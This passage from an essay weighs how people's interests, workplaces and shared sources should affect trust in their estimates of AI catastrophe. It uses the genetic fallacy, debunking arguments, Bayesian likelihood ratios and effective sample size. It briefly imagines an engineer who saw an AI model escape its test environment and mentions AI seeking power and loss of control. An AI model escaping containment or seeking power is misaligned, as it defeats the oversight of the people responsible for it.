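For example, if academics drew 40 pessimistic conclusions for every 20 neutral ones, technical staff in industry would draw about 18. The optimism figures for technical staff and women could be due to chance, but the other six are statistically significant. Leaders were less pessimistic and more optimistic than academics, as one would expect if their position encouraged them to promote AI. The podcast's host may also prefer to invite enthusiastic founders and worried professors.

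These odds cover everything the guests concluded about AI, from surveillance to education, so we can't tell from them who worries about extinction. An academic who worried only about deepfakes could count as pessimistic. The result for women reverses the pattern for chemicals and nuclear power, but a woman who gives neutral answers about AI in schools may still have a high p(doom).

Koçak and colleagues caution that the reasons people give may not be the ones that led them to their opinions. A guest may have become worried because a trusted colleague did, and found the arguments afterwards. The participants in the adversarial collaboration expected their own estimates to shift if their peers changed their minds, but few people would give that as a reason in an interview.

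## Whether a believer's traits and interests bear on the truth of the belief

People on both sides of the AI debate use facts about their opponents as arguments. LeCun says people in AI safety have an agenda, and critics of AI companies say employees are protecting their shares. Such explanations can be accurate without settling how dangerous AI is. Philosophers have tried to work out when the cause of a belief should change confidence in it, and probability theory helps show by how much.

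### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief merely by its origin. German researchers in the Nazi era discovered that smoking harms bystanders, and Hitler gave money to an institute that studied the dangers of tobacco. When Western countries considered smoking bans much later, the tobacco industry drew attention to this history, as the Blog of the APA's *why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021) recounts. That history didn't make smoke any less harmful.

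The writer C. S. Lewis called one form of the mistake Bulverism. In a 1940s essay, he imagined a boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone, because he can assume they are wrong and explain how they came to be so silly.

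Lewis advised checking whether a belief is true before explaining why someone holds it. A man who thinks he has a large bank balance may be guilty of wishful thinking, but the only way to find out is to go through his accounts. If the arithmetic is wrong, psychology may help to explain the error. Lewis also saw that anyone can use Bulverism. In a passage that a reader quotes on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), he wrote that it tries to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons", while we have reasons and no causes. Most people's opinions about AI probably have both reasons and causes.

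Nobody can simply check whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so most people have to rely on the judgement of others, and it matters how those others reached it. The LessWrong post *The Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of Deep Blue, a chess computer. A person who can't evaluate all the possible moves may still trust the computer's advice because they understand how its program searches for a good move.

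### What a bad origin shows

A belief with a bad origin may still be true. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) distinguishes unreliable ways of forming beliefs from anti-reliable ones, which produce more false beliefs than true ones. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes/no questions, is unreliable but right half the time. Learning that someone got a belief from the toy removes a reason to share the belief but gives no reason to think it false. A teenager who believes the opposite of whatever their parents believe may be anti-reliable, but Klement thinks such cases are rare.

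If a safety researcher chose a p(doom) of 30% only to fit in with their friends, we should ignore that number and return to whatever the other evidence supports, which could be 3% or 60%. Similarly, learning that an executive's confidence comes entirely from their share options isn't evidence that a catastrophe is coming.

Klement also describes a case in which it is fair to bring up the causes of a belief. People sometimes argue that many experts worry about extinction and that the best explanation is that they have noticed a real danger. A sceptic can reply that something else explains the worry better, such as who joins the field or who answers surveys. If the sceptic is right, the experts' worry is no longer much evidence of danger. But the reply doesn't weaken the argument from instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on how many people believe it.

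### Debunking arguments

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified because what caused it has no connection with its truth. Many causes of belief are connected with its truth. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) starts with a man who believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and is a good reason for it. Similarly, saying that an engineer fears AI only because they watched a model escape from its test environment would not be a criticism of the engineer.

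Harder cases involve causes that seem irrelevant. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later realised that Oxford's philosophy students tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while Harvard's tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, uses his story to ask when learning of such an influence should lower a person's confidence in a belief.

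A hypothetical AI researcher, Priya, could be in the same position. She had job offers from a safety organisation and a university laboratory, and chose the safety organisation because she liked its city. Five years later she puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. The people who took jobs at the laboratory know the same arguments and put it at 5%.

Priya might say that she was lucky to end up among people who see the danger. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended roughly this response, arguing that good evidence remains good whatever led a person to it. Vavova thinks the same reasoning would also protect beliefs that people should doubt. For example, someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt the belief, even though the hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the capital.

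Vavova imagines an experiment in which people read data about pet therapy and find it convincing. The experimenters then reveal that they showed half of the participants hidden images that made them misread the data. A participant can't reasonably reply that their belief in pet therapy is correct and that they must therefore have been in the other half, because that would use the suspect belief as evidence for itself.

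She proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. If Priya considers the two workplaces equally good at judging AI, setting aside what each concludes, then the gap between their estimates suggests that something other than evidence is influencing people. She could be the one who is mistaken, so she should become less confident, and so should her counterparts at the university.

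Priya could keep more of her confidence if she had independent evidence that her workplace is better placed to judge. Her workplace might test models that the university never sees, or the head of the university laboratory might be so charismatic that students adopt his opinions. She can't count her colleagues' greater concern in their favour, because the question is whether that concern is justified.

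Some philosophers think the same evidence can support more than one rational opinion. That is plausible for AI, since the sceptical and concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration reasoned from different starting points. If both starting points are reasonable, Priya and her counterparts could disagree without anyone being irrational. Vavova replies that people can still apply their own standards inconsistently. A sceptic who accepts a loose theoretical argument that AI will end poverty, but demands a working demonstration before accepting that AI could seek power, has reason to suspect bias even if both standards are reasonable.

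White argues that the worry about irrelevant causes is really a worry about disagreement, so Priya should be troubled that other intelligent people reached a different answer. Vavova objects that a distorting influence can be present even when nobody disagrees, as when a dictator has brainwashed an entire country. Her objection means that unanimity in an AI company or research community isn't much comfort if everyone there has been subject to the same influence.

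Her rule requires evidence that a distortion is likely, because almost any belief could be the product of bias. A rule that required people to prove their own reliability first would undermine nearly everything they believe. "Your salary might be affecting you" is therefore a weak challenge on its own. It would be stronger if data showed that salaries shift people's estimates, but AI Impacts found the same median in industry and academia. *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi 2023) also describes "gray cases," in which an irrelevant influence is a reason to worry about a belief but not to give it up. A natural response is to look for more evidence before doing anything drastic.

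### How much biased testimony is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a group's opinion should change an outsider's. The outsider multiplies their existing odds that the risk is high by a likelihood ratio, the probability of hearing that opinion if the risk is high divided by the probability of hearing it if the risk is low. Suppose a group would voice concern with probability 0.7 if the risk were high and 0.6 if it were low. Hearing its concern would multiply the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.17. If the second probability were only 0.3, the multiplier would be 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33.

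An outsider who starts with a 10% probability that the risk is high would raise it to 11.5% on learning of the first group's concern, or to 20.6% on learning of the second group's. The first group is heavily biased towards alarm, but its concern is still weak evidence that the risk is high. Its concern would be evidence of safety only if the group were more likely to voice it when the risk was low than when it was high, which would make the group anti-reliable in Klement's sense.

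The effect of bias depends on the statement. In the table below, each person privately worries with probability 0.6 if the risk is high and 0.2 if it is low. Someone who gains nothing either way says what they think. Someone who gains from alarm always admits to being worried and, when they aren't worried, claims to be half the time. Someone who gains from calm never invents a worry but, when they are worried, hides it half the time.

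| What the speaker gains from | Voices concern if risk is high / low | Probability of high risk after hearing concern | After hearing reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.6 / 0.2 | 25% | 5% |
| Alarm | 0.8 / 0.6 | 13% | 5% |
| Calm | 0.3 / 0.1 | 25% | 8% |

Testimony counts for more when it goes against the speaker's interest. Concern from the person who gains from calm raises the outsider's estimate from 10% to 25%, while the same words from the person who gains from alarm raise it only to 13%. Reassurance lowers the estimate more when it comes from the person who gains from alarm.

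In this example, testimony against interest counts for exactly as much as the word of a disinterested person. It shows that the speaker is sincere, but a sincere person can still be wrong. Klement similarly argues that when a politician loses campaign money by taking a position on gun control, people may admire her courage, but it would be a fallacy to infer that her position must be correct. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is likewise good evidence that he believed his own warning, but its value as evidence about AI depends on how well he could judge the danger.

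Drug research shows how large the effect of interests can be. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites a study by Friedberg and colleagues (1999) of published reports on new cancer drugs. In that study, 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of the gap may exist because companies pay for studies of drugs that already look promising.

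If 95% of a company's reports on drugs are favourable, a favourable report is weak evidence that a drug is good. Suppose half of the drugs are poor and company-sponsored reports never condemn a good one. All of the good drugs and 90% of the poor ones then receive favourable reports, so a favourable report multiplies the odds that a drug is good by only 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11. An unfavourable report would show that the drug is poor, because no good drug receives one.

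Any such ratios for AI have to be guesses, because we can't observe how often Anthropic's staff would voice concern if AI were safe. But a critic who writes down guesses has to say whether safety researchers would be just as alarmed if the danger were small. To say they would be is to claim much more than that they have an interest in alarm.

### The cost of shared opinion

A thousand people who agree are less convincing if they all got the opinion from the same source. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once an outsider knows what the guru thinks, hearing it from his followers adds no evidence, even if the guru is usually right.

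A second expert's opinion can still be evidence even if the first expert influenced it, provided the second is more likely to agree with a correct concern than a mistaken one. Suppose a first expert voices concern with probability 0.7 when the risk is high and 0.3 when it is low, and a second expert agrees with that concern 80% of the time in either case. The probability that both voice concern is 0.56 if the risk is high and 0.24 if it is low. The ratio is 2.33, the same as for the first expert alone, so the second expert has added no evidence. If the second expert agreed only 40% of the time when the risk was low, the probabilities would be 0.56 and 0.12, and the ratio would double to 4.67.

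For numerical estimates, statisticians can express the cost of shared errors as an effective sample size. Suppose n people each estimate a quantity, and each estimate is the truth plus an error with variance v. If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has an error variance of v ÷ n. If each pair of errors has an average correlation of r, the variance of the average is v × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. The group is therefore only as informative as a smaller number of independent people:

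effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 people and r = 0.2, the effective number is 100 ÷ 20.8, or about 5. Adding more people barely raises it, because it can never exceed 1 ÷ r.

| People in the group | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Ten people whose errors correlate at 0.05 provide more information than a thousand whose errors correlate at 0.2. If the errors of the 1,134 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* correlated at 0.2, the signatories would provide about as much information as five independent people. The same would be true of a thousand sceptics whose shared assumptions made their errors equally correlated.

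Ignoring shared errors can produce absurd results. If 100 people each voiced concern with a likelihood ratio of only 1.17, treating them as independent would multiply the odds by nearly five million. Counting them as five independent people, a rough way to allow for shared errors, would multiply the odds by about 2.

The r in this formula is the correlation between people's errors, and nobody knows its value for AI catastrophe because nobody knows the true risk. Agreement is a poor substitute for r because people also agree when they have all noticed the same fact. Outsiders can look for indirect signs of correlated errors, such as whether people read the same authors, depend on the same funder or learned the subject from one another. Superforecasters who discuss their forecasts together, effective altruists and the staff of a single company all have some of these ties.

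### The same test for both sides

Testing for bias fairly means asking the same questions about everyone, including people one agrees with, whose interests are easier to overlook. The questions are what might distort a person's judgement, in which direction, and what the person could say that would be hard to explain by that distortion.

| Group | Possible distortion | Easy to explain by the distortion | Harder to explain by it |
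|---|---|---|---|
| AI company staff | Pay, shares, loyalty | "Our systems are under control" | "We have no plan for the next generation" |
| Safety researchers funded to study risk | Grants, status, friendships | "The danger is growing" | "I now think the danger is smaller" |
| Academics whose field has lost prominence | Rivalry with the approach that replaced theirs | "These systems are mostly hype" | "They can do things I thought impossible" |
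| People who enjoy risk | Attraction to bold projects | "We should go ahead" | "We should stop" |

It is uncertain whether company staff benefit more from alarm or from reassurance, because talk of danger may also help to sell the product. An outsider who can't tell should discount both to some extent, and has less reason to treat either as a statement made against the speaker's own interest. A resignation that costs the person money is easier to interpret than an executive's speech.

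Safety researchers would lose grants and standing if everyone came to believe that AI was safe, so their alarm is weaker evidence of risk than the same alarm from someone with nothing to gain. By the same reasoning, it is informative that some of the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration lowered their estimates.

The third group would include academics who spent their careers on methods that large language models have displaced. They have a motive to call the new systems a dead end, and perhaps to call a rival's product dangerous. AI Impacts published no risk estimates by research area, so we can't tell whether either motive affects their estimates.

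People who enjoy risk are a special case because their risk tolerance may not affect their estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. An outsider could then trust their estimates and still reject their advice. The argument for discounting their views also lacks direct evidence for its first premise, that a taste for risk affects AI researchers' views on catastrophe.

Goldman warns that a bias across a whole field is harder to detect than one person's. Researchers competing for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders, and an outsider who asks for a second opinion is likely to ask someone in the same field. That could be true of both AI safety, where funding depends on the danger being serious, and mainstream AI research, where funding depends on the technology being promising.

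Discarding the testimony of everyone with a stake in the question would leave mostly people who know little about AI. It is better to give each group's testimony less weight, and to decide how much less before seeing whom that hurts. Someone who halves their trust in a safety researcher because the researcher has a grant should be ready to do the same for a founder who holds shares.

### When a predictor marks knowledge

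Some traits that predict a belief also help people judge whether it is true. For example, NASA's shuttle engineers were worried because they were engineers, but being engineers also gave them better information, and the flight record later supported their concerns.

Familiarity with the arguments for AI risk could work the same way, since experts in Field's survey who knew more about them tended to be more concerned. But knowing a literature is a sign of being right only if the literature is a good guide to its subject. People who know a lot about astrology are probably also more likely to believe in it, because believers are the ones who study it.

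A persuasive case is weaker evidence than it feels. Vavova reports White's point that intelligent and articulate philosophers can make a compelling case for a false view. If a good speaker would convince 60% of an audience when the argument for AI catastrophe is sound and 50% when it is subtly flawed, being convinced multiplies the odds that it is sound by only 1.2. Readers who also study the best objections can judge the argument better, as long as they become more likely to reject the flawed argument than the sound one.

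Track records offer a more direct test. Goldman observes that people who aren't experts may later be able to check an answer that only experts can give today. Most people can't predict an eclipse, for example, but anyone can see whether an astronomer's prediction came true. If researchers who know the safety literature were better at predicting how AI systems will behave in next year's tests, that would suggest their familiarity with it reflects knowledge. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk, but few of those questions were about whether AI systems would obey people.

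Until such records exist, outsiders can watch how experts argue. Goldman suggests that if one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, even a listener who can't judge the answers has some evidence that the first knows more. He adds that speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge because debaters can practise them. This method wouldn't have separated the two sides in the adversarial collaboration very well, since each could summarise the other's arguments.

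### Changes of mind

A person's opinions about AI can change within a year while their gender, childhood and basic temperament stay much the same, so those opinions can't depend only on such things. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

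Paul Christiano also became more worried in 2026. By September he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers. He had already worked on AI safety for at least a decade, but he changed his mind about how soon this could happen. Patel's revision was also about timelines, so neither case shows a sceptic about catastrophe becoming a believer.

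Fixed traits alone can't explain such changes, but they can affect how people respond to news. If an anxious person and a relaxed one both saw AI prove a famous theorem, only the anxious one might conclude that people are losing control. Friends, employers and incentives can also influence beliefs, and they sometimes change at the same time as the evidence. Christiano, for example, gave his warning when he was joining OpenAI's board. Explanations other than new evidence therefore remain possible, though the timing doesn't suggest that the new position caused his view.

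Well-known changes of mind are also a selected sample. Suppose that over a year 100 commentators become more worried and 100 become less worried, and that journalists report half of the changes toward worry and a tenth of the changes away from it. The public hears of 50 people who became more worried and 10 who became less worried, even though overall opinion hasn't changed. People who look at the same evidence and keep their view don't make the news.

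Repeated surveys of the same people avoid most of this problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, experts and superforecasters both raised their ratings of AI's importance between 2025 and 2026. The two groups differ in training and social circle, so both were probably responding to what AI had done, though they may also have been responding to the same news coverage.

Repeated changes in one direction can also reveal a mistake in the earlier estimates. A person who expects to be more worried next year already has a reason to be more worried now, so careful forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way their estimates will move. If people keep being surprised by fast progress, they have probably been adjusting too little each time. The same would apply to people who keep postponing the date of a disaster they expect.

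Someone who hears about a change of mind should not count the same evidence twice. A reader who knows about AI's results in mathematics has already had the chance to take them into account. For that reader, Patel's announcement adds only his judgement of what those results imply for AI research, and the weight it deserves depends on how accurate his past judgements of this kind have been.
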